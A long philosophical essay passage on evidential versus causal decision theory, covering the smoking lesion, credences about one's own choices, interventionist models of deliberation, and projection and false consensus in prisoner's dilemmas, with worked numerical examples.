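The woman has read the smoking survey but hasn't noticed whether she has the craving. She puts her risk of cancer at about 75% if she smokes, 30% if she doesn't and 50% overall. To be consistent, she must also have a credence of about 45% that she will smoke. If she can't have that credence, she can't put her overall risk of cancer at 50% either.

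Once she notices the craving, her risk is 82% whether or not she smokes. The denominator of the formula is then zero, so her credence about cancer no longer determines a credence about smoking. The strong claim therefore leaves gaps in her beliefs about cancer only if her choice is still evidence about it. The claim also implies that P(F | K) may not exist, so one can't always test whether a choice is evidence by comparing P(F | A and K) with P(F | K). One can instead compare the probability of F given the act with that given the alternative.

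Levi goes much further and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, because the participant would have to assign a probability to her own choice. A predictor's reliability is often stated as the probability of a choice given the prediction. To get from this to the probability of a prediction given the choice, she needs a probability for each prediction, and these figures together determine a probability for her choice. But Levi's conclusion doesn't follow if her information already has the form that evidential theory needs, such as a record showing that 90% of people who took one box found the million. Rabinowicz points out that a suitably weakened evidential theory can use such conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to the acts.

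### Where does the credence go?

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects Levi's and Spohn's arguments and worries about the gaps they would leave in an agent's credences. In the standard Bayesian picture, an agent changes her credences in response to new evidence. But suppose she thinks at noon that she is 50% likely to order red wine with dinner, and at seven the waiter comes and she starts to deliberate. According to the strong claim, her credence then disappears and comes back once she has decided. She hasn't learned anything that undermines it, so it isn't clear why it should disappear.

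Hájek also finds it odd that people at the next table could have a credence about what a diner will order when she couldn't. She knows everything they know about her, and can feel her own inclinations too. Someone might also work out from a detailed file what a stranger is likely to do, then discover that the file is about herself. If people couldn't have credences about their own choices, she would have to lose hers when she recognised her name.

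Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like this are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, because she is reconsidering and doesn't have a new credence yet. A detective who knows less might have a settled view while Marple's is suspended, so it isn't strange that the better-informed person has the gap.

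The Marple example is a good answer to the worry that gaps in credence are inherently mysterious, but it doesn't explain why deliberation should create one, since the diner has no new clue to think about. Marple could also reasonably bet on the butler while she walks, if someone insisted. Liu and Price accept that a model could keep her old credence on record, marked as out of date. They think a deeper explanation of what makes deliberation special lies in how people know their own minds.

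### Toast today and toast tomorrow

If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you usually look out of the window rather than examine your mind. The philosopher Roy Edgley called this feature of one's own thinking *transparency*, because you answer the question about your belief by answering a question about the weather. This doesn't work for other people's beliefs or for beliefs you held last year, which require evidence about what the person thinks or thought.

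In his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran explains this by distinguishing two ways to find out about one's own mind. The theoretical way is to collect evidence about oneself, as one would about anyone else. The deliberative way is to make up one's mind and know the result because one has just reached it. Moran extends this to action, where someone who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what there is most reason to do.

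Liu and Price argue that this is what is right about Levi's slogan. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding, and the owner can charge him if he then leaves the toast. He answers the second by predicting, which carries no such commitment. After a week of the guest's wrong predictions, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast *today*. If the guest is still deciding, he can only take the two questions to be the same.

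The guest might have a phone that predicts his breakfasts from his past orders, and it might display 85% while he hesitates. Liu and Price don't think this is a counterexample, because the phone isn't responsible for what he decides and so they don't count it as part of the agent in the relevant sense. If someone prefers to call the guest and the phone together an agent, Liu and Price accept that this extended agent has act credences.

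They also think much of the dispute with Joyce is about words. Joyce describes a half-formed intention as a partial belief about what one will do, while Levi and Ramsey describe it as something other than a belief. But all of them think the agent's past record shouldn't settle the matter for her while she is choosing. On this reading, the deliberating agents in Skyrms's model may keep their credences, as long as these represent how far they have come towards a decision and not how people like them usually behave.

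That settles some of the disagreement, but probably not all. The guest can understand the 85% on the phone and know that the phone is usually right. He can't give the forecast as his order, but it is hard to see why he must stop believing it when the owner walks up to his table. Moran himself allows that a person may have a purely predictive basis for knowing what he will do. Transparency seems to explain why a forecast can't replace a decision, but not why someone who is deciding couldn't also have a forecast.

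### Can one decide what one likes?

The guest knows what he has chosen because he chose it. He may not know what he likes in the same way, and philosophers disagree about how far transparency applies to desires.

Moran's account fits desires that depend on reasons. Someone who wonders whether she wants to change jobs will think about the pay, the commute and the colleagues, and what she wants will usually follow from what she concludes. Other desires, such as hunger, arise without deliberation. Moran recognises this difference, and his deliberative way of knowing doesn't apply to hunger, because people don't become hungry by concluding that they should eat.

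Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), applies transparency more widely. On his account, people find out what they want by considering which options are desirable. Someone who notices that a swim would be desirable can infer that she wants to swim. Byrne thinks she is detecting a desire she already had, using a fact about the swim as her evidence, whereas Moran thinks her knowledge comes from making up her mind. A depressed person may see that a swim would be desirable and still not want one, so the inference isn't perfectly safe, and Byrne allows other evidence to override it.

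Neither account covers tastes very well. A customer might judge decaf desirable because she wants to sleep, and correctly infer that she wants decaf, but that wouldn't tell her whether she likes it. To find that out, she has to drink some. Tasting is somewhat transparent, since she attends to the coffee and not to herself, but she isn't making up her mind about how it tastes, and she can be wrong. If the blind tasting shows that she prefers the coffee she has been calling inferior, she can't reply that the matter was hers to decide.

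So transparency applies best to choices. It also applies to preferences to the extent that they follow from judgements about the options, but it applies to tastes only in the limited sense that one usually learns about a taste by attending to the thing one likes. This is consistent with the example of the two tickets in the café, where the customer could make herself win the bet on her order but not the bet on her taste.

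It also matters for the tickle defence, which requires the smoker to treat her craving as evidence of the gene while she is still deciding whether to smoke. Levi's argument allows this because the craving isn't one of her options. She can even be 80% confident that she has it. She knows her decision by making it, but the decision can still be evidence once she has made it. On Moran's account, she gains ordinary knowledge about a particular person, which she could pass on to someone else. Her doctor could then use it to revise his estimate of her risk. She could do the same, unless what she knows about herself screens it off.

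### A resolution with a 30% record

The dispute matters most in practice to people with good evidence that they won't do what they decide to do. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova presses this point against Hájek with a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of training for a marathon, but she has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. It seems irrational for her to believe that she will keep this one. But if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely make it. People make resolutions like this whenever they marry or try to quit smoking, and Vavova thinks it would be unacceptable to conclude that they are all irrational or insincere, or should give up. She raises the same problem for women considering a career in philosophy, where women held an estimated 16.6% of full-time faculty jobs.

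Vavova compares the runner with someone who would certainly train but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But unlike the result of a lottery, whether the runner keeps training is up to her. If she thinks of her own persistence as a lottery, she misjudges what she controls, and that mistake may cause her to give up.

Vavova doesn't conclude that the runner should ignore her record. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to quit alone during a stressful month. To see how much ignoring the record can matter, suppose the runner values finishing the marathon at 100 and dropping out at −20. Joining a running club would lower the value of either outcome by 5 and raise her chance of finishing from 30% to 50%.

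| | Value if she uses her record | Value if she is certain she will finish |
|---|---|---|
| Trains alone | 0.3 · 100 − 0.7 · 20 = 16 | 100 |
| Joins the club | 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 20 − 5 = 35 | 95 |

If she ignores her record, she skips the club and will probably drop out. On Hájek's view she can use the 30% figure throughout. Levi can recommend the club too, because he lets her predict her later choices. When she signs up in October, she can forecast whether she will run on a wet morning in February. But when that morning comes, he would say she shouldn't give the run a probability while she decides whether to go. She might still reasonably consider how likely she is to run on later mornings, since one training run is of little use if she is about to give up.

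The opposite danger is to use the forecast to avoid deciding. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says that he will gamble it away. He agrees that there are better uses for it. He says he isn't defending the plan, only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. The forecast may well be accurate, but the decision is still his to make. If he took the forecast seriously as evidence, he could ask someone else to look after the money.

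Exactly how confident the runner should be is harder to say, and Vavova sketches two possibilities. One is that because the outcome is up to her, she may be more confident of success than her record suggests. Betting on that confidence could lose money. If 100 people with the same record each thought they had a 50% chance, each would be willing to pay up to 50 for a ticket that paid 100 for finishing. If they all paid 50, and the tickets didn't motivate more of them to train, 30 would finish and the group would pay 5,000 to win back 3,000. Vavova also suggests that the runner could instead treat the 30% figure as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, and be less sure that it is the right estimate for her. This seems more promising, since a change in her circumstances could make her past a poor guide, while nothing she does will change the lottery.

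Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that a deliberating agent can do better than this, because her beliefs about an immediately available act are so closely tied to its causes that she can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. This is plausible for someone deciding whether to get out of a chair. It gives the runner much less reason for confidence about February, because she presumably meant her past resolutions when she made them and still broke most of them.

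## A smoker whose decision is modelled as an intervention

Joyce proposed that an agent who is deciding can produce evidence strong enough to outweigh what she knows about people like her. A bolder view is that she should treat her act as if it had no earlier causes while she is deciding. A smoker who did this would accept that the gene makes other people smoke, but she would think of smoking her own next cigarette as an intervention that the gene does not influence. She would then learn nothing about the gene from her choice, even if she had never noticed a craving.

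### Chocolate before a migraine

*Egan and Agents* takes up an example that Huw Price published in 1991. In it, doctors have discovered that a bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that the chocolate itself doesn't cause the migraine. This seems to be good news for Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraine, because giving up chocolate won't spare him any headaches. But a friend who sees him unwrap a bar at breakfast would be right to expect a migraine later, and evidential theory seems to imply that Coco shouldn't eat it.

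Price questions whether Coco should have the same probabilities as his friend. In *Agency and probabilistic causality*, he argued that a probabilistic theory of causation can avoid spurious causes, such as the chocolate, if it appeals to agency. Two years later, he and Peter Menzies proposed understanding causation through "agent probabilities", which, as Price recalls, may differ from an observer's. To find an agent probability, the agent supposes that he acts freely, so that the act's history begins with his decision, and asks how likely the outcome would then be. If the history of Coco's eating the chocolate begins with his decision, the bodily state didn't cause him to eat it, so his eating it is no sign of a migraine.

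In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) gives a reason for thinking of one's acts this way when deliberating. A decision-maker's options are the acts she controls directly, such as striking a match, and the things she can bring about only through those acts. She treats everything else as fixed for this decision, including all that she knows or could find out before she chooses. Nothing can be both an option and fixed, because she can't use what her deliberation will settle as an input to it or, in Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge".

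This explains why Coco can't treat "I am going to eat it" as background information, but it doesn't show that eating the chocolate would not be evidence of a migraine. His bodily state is on one list and eating the chocolate is on the other, but he can still think that the state is more probable given that he eats the chocolate. He could think this even if Levi were right that he has no credence about what he will eat. To rule this out, Price must also suppose that the act has no history before the decision.

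### Cutting the arrow from the gene

Clark Glymour helped to develop a way of drawing causes as arrows between variables. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), he and Meek used these diagrams to argue that much of the debate between evidential and causal theorists is misplaced. Both sides could agree that an agent should take the option with the best expected value, given that she takes it. They disagree about whether she should work out what is likely given an event, such as her smoking, or given an action that brings the event about.

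Here the smoker's action is an intervention, which Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes as severing a variable from all its usual causes and forcing it to take a particular value. Philosophers and statisticians write P(cancer | do(smoke)) for the probability of cancer when an intervention makes the person smoke. In the smoker's diagram, arrows run from the gene to the craving, from the craving to smoking, and from the gene to cancer. Intervening on smoking removes only the arrow from the craving to smoking.

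The Causal Markov Condition connects the diagrams to probabilities. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* explains that two variables must be independent unless one directly or indirectly causes the other, they have a common cause, or the probabilities are conditioned on a common effect of both. Reichenbach's principle follows from this condition. An intervention comes from outside the diagram, so the gene doesn't cause it, and it affects only smoking and whatever smoking causes. Since smoking doesn't cause cancer in this story, the intervention must be independent of both the gene and the cancer.

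The risk of cancer is therefore the same as in the whole population:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(gene) · P(cancer | gene) + P(no gene) · P(cancer | no gene)

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5

The sum for do(abstain) is identical. An insurer who only observes that a customer smokes would use the same formula but weight the gene at 81% and no gene at 19%, because 365 of the 450 smokers in the survey are carriers. These weights give the insurer's figure of 75%.

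| What the smoker knows or assumes | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the survey | 75% | 30% |
| The survey, and that her decision is an intervention | 50% | 50% |
| That she has the craving | 82% | 82% |
| That she has the craving, and that her decision is an intervention | 82% | 82% |
| That she has the gene | 90% | 90% |

In every row but the first, smoking is better by 10, the value of the pleasure. Self-knowledge and intervention lead to very different beliefs about cancer, even though both favour smoking by the same amount. That agreement makes them easy to mistake for the same thing, and Vassend does treat the tickle defence as a way for evidential theory to imitate causal theory.

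### The same advice at different risks

A smoker who notices her craving learns before she chooses that she probably carries the gene, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. If she instead treats her decision as an intervention, her choice is again no evidence about the gene, but she has learned nothing about whether she carries it. Her probability of carrying it is 50%, the average of the 82% she would reach if she checked for a craving and found one and the 18% she would reach if she found none.

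If she has already noticed the craving, cutting the arrow into smoking won't return the probability to 50%. The arrow from the gene to the craving remains, so the craving is still just as good a sign of the gene.

This matters when she has another decision to make. Suppose a treatment would prevent the cancer but lower her utility by 60, while the cancer would lower it by 100. The treatment is worth taking if her risk of cancer is above 60%. A smoker who knows about her craving should take it. A smoker who only assumes that her decision is an intervention estimates her risk at 50% and turns the treatment down, although she may well have the craving too.

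The intervention model has the advantage of requiring much less self-knowledge. It gives the right answer for Demski's smoke-loving robots, which can't read their own preferences. It also works when the gene itself moves the hand, where introspection couldn't help. Under an intervention on smoking, people with the craving have an 82% risk whether or not they smoke.

### Is the smoker really intervening?

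A decision can actually be an intervention. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin to decide whether to smoke, and all follow the result. About 250 of the 500 smokers and 250 of the 500 abstainers will be carriers. Half of each group will get cancer, as the model predicts.

The people in the survey smoked or abstained largely because of what they craved, not because of a coin toss, so 81% of the smokers carried the gene, compared with 25% of the abstainers. A smoker who deliberates carefully resembles them more than she resembles the coin-tossers, because she counts her craving as a reason to smoke, as any decision theory would tell her to. The gene causes the craving, so it influences her decision through her deliberation. If she left the craving out, she would escape the gene's influence, but she would also be ignoring her only reason to smoke.

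Eells's defence relies on the gene influencing the smoker's decision through her desires, and an intervention would remove that influence. If her decision follows from a craving the gene gave her, it isn't cut off from the gene. So in the ordinary version of the story, her decision isn't an intervention. At most, she regards it as one while deciding.

The philosopher James Woodward, whose criticisms Price discusses, objects more generally to relying on the agent's sense of freedom. He holds that human actions are events like any others and count as interventions only if they have the right causal characteristics. An experimenter might freely choose to give patients a drug and find that those who take it recover more often. But the drug might do nothing, and the patients might recover because being given a pill makes them feel cared for. Her act would then be free but not count as an intervention,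 because it affected recovery by a route other than the drug. In the smoker's case, the problem is instead what influenced her act.

The smoker can think of her act as an intervention when it is not one, and the difference matters after she has smoked. Suppose she never noticed a craving, smoked, and is now deciding whether to have the treatment. If she still thinks of her act as an intervention, she puts her risk at 50% and declines the treatment. Her doctor treats her as an ordinary smoker, puts her risk at 75% and recommends it. If she came to smoke in the same way as the people in the survey, the doctor is right, and she would be foolish to refuse. Assuming that her act is an intervention may be useful while she is deciding whether to smoke, but she should drop the assumption once she has decided.

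An evidential theorist might not be sure whether her decision is an intervention. Suppose she is 50% confident that it is, and that she is as likely to smoke as to abstain if so. Otherwise, she expects to be like the people in the survey. Her risk is then about 62% if she smokes and 39% if she abstains, so abstaining is still the better choice under evidential theory. Smoking would look better only if she were more than about 78% confident that she was intervening.

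Stern describes how a defender of the model can avoid this calculation. The defender says that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore set aside every possibility in which she isn't intervening, however probable it is. She still uses the same formula for evidential value, but applies it to genuine decisions instead of acts.

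In Newcomb's problem, this means that the participant must evaluate her options as if she were intervening, even when she is nearly sure that the predictor has foreseen her choice and hence that she isn't. If the predictor has filled half of the boxes, taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

People sometimes have good reason to plan for a possibility they think unlikely. A committee member may decide how to vote by supposing that the others have tied, even though she doubts they have, because her vote won't change the result otherwise. Someone who cares only about what her choice brings about can likewise decide by supposing that she is intervening, even if she thinks it unlikely. An evidential theorist has no such reason to ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, because her choice would still be good or bad news about the box. Stern claims that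 the proposal turns a clash of decision rules into a dispute about what a genuine choice is. It does, though each side seems likely to pick the account of choice that suits its rule.

Price doesn't think the agent's point of view always removes the correlation. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) sides with causal theorists in realistic cases but recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. He suggests defining causation partly by the principle that causal beliefs should guide the conditional credences that evidential theory uses. A choice predicted by a superhuman predictor would then be a case of strange causation, and the two theories would agree about it. Glymour and Meek's model rules out this exception because it defines any intervention as independent of the prediction.

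### Knowing the result in advance

So far the model has done what causal theorists want. But Stern shows that it can fail even if its main assumption is correct and the agent really is intervening. The failure comes from what he calls exotic evidence, which is evidence about something the agent's own choice helps to cause.

In his Birthweight Problem, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. A baby can be underweight because its mother smoked or because it has a genetic condition, and underweight babies whose mothers smoked are more likely to survive. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she take it up?

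Some invented figures illustrate the effect of the oracle's news. Suppose 10% of babies have the condition, and all of these are underweight. Of the others, 50% are underweight if the mother smokes and 5% if she doesn't. Suppose also that 2,000 mothers decide whether to smoke by tossing a coin, so that smoking is an intervention.

| | Babies with the condition | Other underweight babies | Share of underweight babies with the condition |
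|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mothers smoke | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 1,000 mothers abstain | 100 | 45 | 69% |

Smoking doesn't affect the condition, which 100 babies in each group have. But once the woman knows that her baby will be underweight, her smoking would lower the probability of the condition from 69% to 18%, because it would be another explanation for the low weight. This correlation is consistent with the Causal Markov Condition, because smoking and the condition both cause low weight, which she has taken into account. The letter about termites worked in much the same way. An evidential theorist who treats her options as interventions will therefore smoke, but a causal theorist won't.

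Stern earlier answered that the woman should also imagine her baby's weight as set from outside. The low weight is then unrelated to either smoking or genes, the probability of the condition is 10% whatever she does, and she abstains. This gives the causal theorist's ranking, but 10% isn't a credible estimate of her baby's risk after what the oracle has told her. The smoker's 50% wasn't a credible estimate either.

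One can also reply that there are no oracles, but many decision theorists want a theory that covers such cases, and Hitchcock (2016) extended Glymour and Meek's approach to crystal balls and time travellers. The other problem Stern raises is harder to dismiss because it can arise in ordinary life.

### Two forecasters and two doctors

The Causal Markov Condition is plausible as a rule about objective chances, but a reasonable person's credences can violate it. Stern imagines someone who is sure that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on a certain day have no causal connection. One meteorologist gives each event an 80% chance, and another gives each 40%. She knows that one meteorologist is right but has no idea which, so she puts the probability of bad air at 60%. Then it rains in New Orleans. Rain was twice as likely if the first meteorologist was right, so she should now be two-thirds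 confident in that forecast, which raises her credence in bad air to about 67%. Rain is therefore evidence of bad air for her, even though both meteorologists think the two events are independent.

The same can happen with a choice. Suppose the smoker trusts two doctors equally. One tells her that 80% of people in her town carry the gene and that there is an 80% chance she will decide to smoke. The other tells her that 20% carry it and that there is a 40% chance she will decide to smoke. Both say that her decision will be a true intervention, with no connection to her genes. If she decides to smoke, the first doctor is probably right, and her credence that she has the gene should be 60%. If she decides to abstain, it should be 35%. Her risk of cancer is then 58% if she smokes and 38% if she abstains, so according to evidential theory she should abstain.

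The problem would disappear if the doctors agreed on her chance of smoking, since smoking would no longer favour one doctor's view over the other's. Stern proves this in general and proposes two ways to guarantee it. Under *Chance Transparency*, an agent makes a genuine choice only if she is certain of her chance of taking each option. Under *Chance Indifference*, she makes a genuine choice only if all her options have the same chance.

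Transparency does not address cases with oracles, but Indifference does, because exotic evidence changes the chances of the agent's options. Of the 695 underweight babies in the table, 550 have mothers who smoke. The oracle's news that the baby will be underweight therefore raises the chance that the woman will smoke from 50% to 79%. She no longer has a genuine choice, so a decision theory cannot get the case wrong.

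Stern finds some common sense in indifference, the requirement that the chances favour no option, since a choice may not seem fully one's own when they do. But he allows that the requirement may be naive, and says its failure would be a new argument against the causal theorist's advice. Indifference would also exclude many choices, possibly including the smoker's. Of the people with her craving, 80% smoke. If that is also her own chance of smoking, she isn't making a genuine choice, and the theory has no advice for her. This is a serious drawback in a theory that was supposed to help people with cravings.

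Glymour and Meek assume that nobody has in fact intervened, which gives every intervention the same probability, zero. The conditional probabilities that evidential theory needs are then undefined, so Stern concludes that anyone who uses this assumption to avoid the issue has already left evidential theory.

### A craving isn't an option

The smoker can't treat her craving as set from outside, even if she may treat her act that way, because thinking of the craving differently won't change how she came to have it. She is one of the 500 people with the craving, and 410 of them (82%) get cancer. If her craving were set from outside, it would be no evidence of the gene, and her risk would fall back to 50%.

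On Price's picture of deliberation, the smoker treats smoking as an option and her craving as fixed. She can abstain by deciding to, but she can't make herself dislike tobacco that way. There is therefore some truth in her thought that smoking is up to her, even if the gene has influenced her. It would be a mistake for her to think the same of her craving, and she has no other ground for cutting the arrow that leads to it.

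She may still be able to change her tastes indirectly, as people do when they train themselves to drink coffee without sugar. Suppose she takes a pill that removes the craving. Her new indifference to tobacco is no evidence about the gene, because the pill produced it. But her earlier craving is as strong evidence as before, so her risk stays at 82% rather than falling to 18%, the risk for people who never had the craving.

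An intervention can even cause a taste. If a laboratory gave a craving for cigarettes to 1,000 people chosen at random, half of them would be carriers and half would get cancer. A person who knew that her craving came from the laboratory could rightly disregard it as evidence that she is a carrier. That requires knowing the craving's origin, as someone who has just tossed a coin knows what led to her act. Most people don't know where their tastes come from.

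Preferences are a mixed case. If the smoker concludes that cigarettes are too expensive, she may come to prefer abstaining, and she can regard that change as her own doing. But her craving also influenced how she ranked the options, and it stays on the fixed list. Whichever option she prefers, she should leave her estimate of the risk at 82%.

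## A prisoner's dilemma between similar players

The smoker's choice might reveal something about her own body. In a game, an agent may instead care about what someone else is choosing at the same moment. Two women grew up in the same town, went to the same school and learned much the same ideas about how to treat strangers. Each must decide whether to cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, and they will never meet again.

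| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 50 each | 0 for her, 60 for the other |
| She defects | 60 for her, 0 for the other | 10 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. She gets 10 more by defecting, whatever the other woman does, so according to causal theory she should defect. But if both defect, they get 10 each, when they could have had 50 each by cooperating.

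Their upbringing is a common cause, so each woman can learn about the other by looking at herself. On evidential theory, her options are worth:

V(cooperate) = 50 · P(other cooperates | she cooperates)

V(defect) = 10 + 50 · P(other cooperates | she defects)

Cooperating is better if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 20 percentage points. Whether the gap is that large depends on what she already knows about herself and people like her.

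### A sample of one

People tend to expect others to act as they do. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "REPENT". *Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) reports that those who agreed thought 63.5% of their peers would agree too, while those who refused thought only 23.3% would. In an everyday example from the research blog Data Colada, people who had just bought laundry detergent guessed that 69% of others had bought some, while those who hadn't bought any guessed 29%. The true figure was 42%.

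Ross and his colleagues called this the *false consensus effect*. They thought it irrational, partly because the two groups' estimates can't both be right, and partly because one person is a tiny sample. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, disagreed in 1989, arguing that people who behave differently have different evidence and so should give different estimates.

Suppose the woman has no idea what share of people cooperate in this game. Call the share q, and let every value from 0 to 1 be equally likely. If she treats herself as one random draw from the population, then her cooperating favours the higher values of q:

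P(other cooperates | she cooperates) = average of q² / average of q = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

By the same reasoning, a defector should expect one third of others to cooperate. That is 33 points below what a cooperator should expect, close to the 40-point gap in the sandwich-board study.

Dawes argued that even a sample of one is informative, because if the first observation were worth nothing, the second would be too, and so on for a sample of any size. In a later paper, Dawes (1999) points out that correlation is symmetric, so if the frequency of a behaviour is evidence of what one person will do, then what one person does is evidence of its frequency, even when that person is oneself.

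With these probabilities, an evidentialist values cooperating at 2/3 · 50 = 33.3 and defecting at 10 + 1/3 · 50 = 26.7, so she should cooperate.

Very little more information changes this. If she has watched one stranger cooperate and another defect, her own choice moves her estimate only to 60% or 40%, and both options are worth 30. If she has watched two of each, cooperating is worth 28.6 and defecting is worth 31.4. So at these payoffs, Dawes's argument supports cooperation only for someone who knows almost nothing about how people play.

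### Knowing one's type before choosing

In Dawes's calculation, a player's choice is the first thing she learns about people like herself. But she may already know that she is a cooperative type, because she has always felt drawn to sharing. Suppose that knowledge alone makes her two-thirds confident that the other woman will cooperate, and her choice adds nothing to that confidence.

| Her evidence about the other woman | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
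|---|---|---|
| Her choice, with no other information | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Her known cooperative type | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Her known uncooperative type | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Knowing that she is cooperative raises the value of both options by the same amount, so it doesn't give her a reason to cooperate. As with the smoker's craving, her type screens off her choice from the other player's.

These figures count only money. If she also enjoyed mutual cooperation for its own sake, and the enjoyment was worth more than 15 to her, she should cooperate on either theory. But then she wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma, because she would rather share the 100 than take 60 from a cooperator.

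If every cooperative type made the calculation in the middle row, all of them would defect, and being a cooperative type would no longer be a sign that the other woman will cooperate. The 43.3 is right only if the other woman acts on her character without making this calculation, or if few people make it.

Ahmed makes a related point in a passage that Neal quotes. He accepts that the tickle defence works if the common cause gives both players an inclination, since each can notice her own. But they might instead share a chancy way of deliberating. Then a player couldn't work out what she will decide even if she knew all her beliefs, desires and inclinations. She can find out only by deciding, so until then either decision is a sign of what the other woman will do. This seems right, and it means that "type" has to include more than tastes if knowing her type is to screen off her decision from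 the other woman's. She must also know how people of her type behave, since she could be sure that she is the sharing sort without knowing what that sort do when a stranger's money is at stake.

Game theorists usually assume that a player's estimate of what the other will do stays the same whichever act she considers. In a game with types, chance first gives each player a set of private characteristics, called her type, and the players' types may be correlated. Each player learns her own type and uses only that to estimate the other's. She then picks the act that does best against what the other's possible types will do. On this approach, similarity can make a player more hopeful that the other will cooperate, but defecting is still better for her.

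Types are nevertheless enough to produce a false consensus effect among perfectly rational people. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, proves this with a simple model. The world is in one of two equally likely states, which here could be a cooperative culture and an uncooperative one. Each player privately receives a signal that matches the state with probability p, which is above one half, and simply acts on it. The chance that another player has the same signal is:

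q = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 80%, then q is 68%. A player with the cooperative signal cooperates and is 68% confident that the next person will too, while a player with the other signal defects and is 32% confident that the next person will cooperate. They also disagree about what others expect of them. The cooperator thinks others give her, on average, a 56.5% chance of cooperating, because q² + (1 − q)² = 0.565. The defector thinks they give her 43.5%. The correlation gets weaker at each further level of belief about belief, but it never reaches zero.

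In this model a player's beliefs don't influence what she does, yet anyone who knew her beliefs could tell how she had acted. Vanberg uses it to challenge how researchers have interpreted experiments on guilt. People who cooperate in these experiments also say that others expect them to, which researchers had taken as a sign that people cooperate to avoid disappointing others. Changing the conditions of the experiment doesn't necessarily show whether expectations cause cooperation. If an announcement makes a quarter of all players cooperate regardless of their signals, cooperation will go up, and the cooperative types' confidence in others will rise from 68% to 76%. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the higher expectations caused the extra cooperation.

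In an undated version of the note, Vanberg suggests that the signal could be a taste or a theory about how one ought to behave. The theory may matter more in practice. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports larger false consensus effects for questions that people can interpret in several ways. Participants who chose differently had also understood the alternatives differently, and participants tended to choose alike when the experimenters led them to understand the alternatives in the same way. Two women from the same town might therefore play alike because both see the game as a test of trust, or because both see it as a contest, and neither would discover this by examining her tastes.

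### Do people project their type or their choice?

In the prisoner's dilemma itself, it is hard to tell how players' choices and beliefs are connected. Rubinstein and Salant (2016), in *Isn't everyone like me?*, had 184 people play it with the payoffs above and then rank the four outcomes. About 36% ranked mutual cooperation best and cooperating with a defector worst. These people have good reason to cooperate if they think others will, so a belief that others will cooperate may cause their choice rather than result from it. Another 39% cared only about their own payoff, which makes defecting better for them whatever they believe. Of these, 83% defected, a choice consistent with any belief they might report.

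Rubinstein and Salant therefore designed a game in which the two explanations make opposite predictions.

| | The other chooses A | The other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses A | 30 each | 30 for her, 70 for the other |
| She chooses B | 70 for her, 30 for the other | 0 each |

Choosing A always pays 30. Choosing B pays 70, but only if the other player chooses A. The more confident a self-interested player is that others will choose A, the more reason she has to choose B. If people base their choices on their beliefs, those who choose A should be the ones who think others are less likely to choose it.

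The participants were current and former students from many countries, and almost all of them had taken a course in game theory. They played online against an anonymous opponent, and five randomly drawn pairs received their payoffs in dollars. Of 604 respondents, Rubinstein and Salant dropped 12 whose estimates didn't add up and 45 who ranked both choosing B at least as high as both choosing A. The remaining 547 ranked the outcomes first. Some then chose an act before estimating how others would choose, while the rest gave the estimate before choosing.

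About 74% were "materialistic", which meant that they ranked getting 70 first and getting 0 last. Their answers were as follows.

| Order | Own choice | People | Average estimate of the share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, then estimate | A | 129 | 60.4% |
| Choice, then estimate | B | 75 | 46.3% |
| Estimate, then choice | A | 115 | 58.7% |
| Estimate, then choice | B | 89 | 51.0% |

The pattern is the reverse of what we would expect from self-interested players. In the first group, people who chose A gave estimates at which B would have paid 42 on average, more than the 30 they took. People who chose B gave estimates at which it would have paid only 32. Among those who chose first, one of the nine people with an estimate below 20% had chosen A, compared with 85% of the 27 people with an estimate between 80% and 99%.

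The experiment also bears on whether people generalise from their preferences or from their choices. Another 13% of participants were "cooperative" and ranked the outcome where both choose A as best, or equal best. Of these 72 people, 68 chose A, and on average they thought about 60% of others would, which is almost the same as the average for materialistic people who chose A. So beliefs varied with people's choices more than with their preferences, and even people with broadly similar preferences had different beliefs when they chose differently.

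This favours the choice, but not conclusively. A ranking of four outcomes leaves out, among other things, how much someone dislikes risk. A cautious person might choose A and expect others to be cautious too, in which case her caution is the type and the choice adds no information. When participants gave the estimate first, the gap between the two groups was still 7.7 points, compared with 14.1 when they chose first. Some of the projection must therefore have come from an inclination they already had, unless they had made up their minds while reading the rules. Rubinstein and Salant offer another explanation for the smaller gap, speculating that people who had to think about their opponents first were more likely to reason strategically and move away from A.

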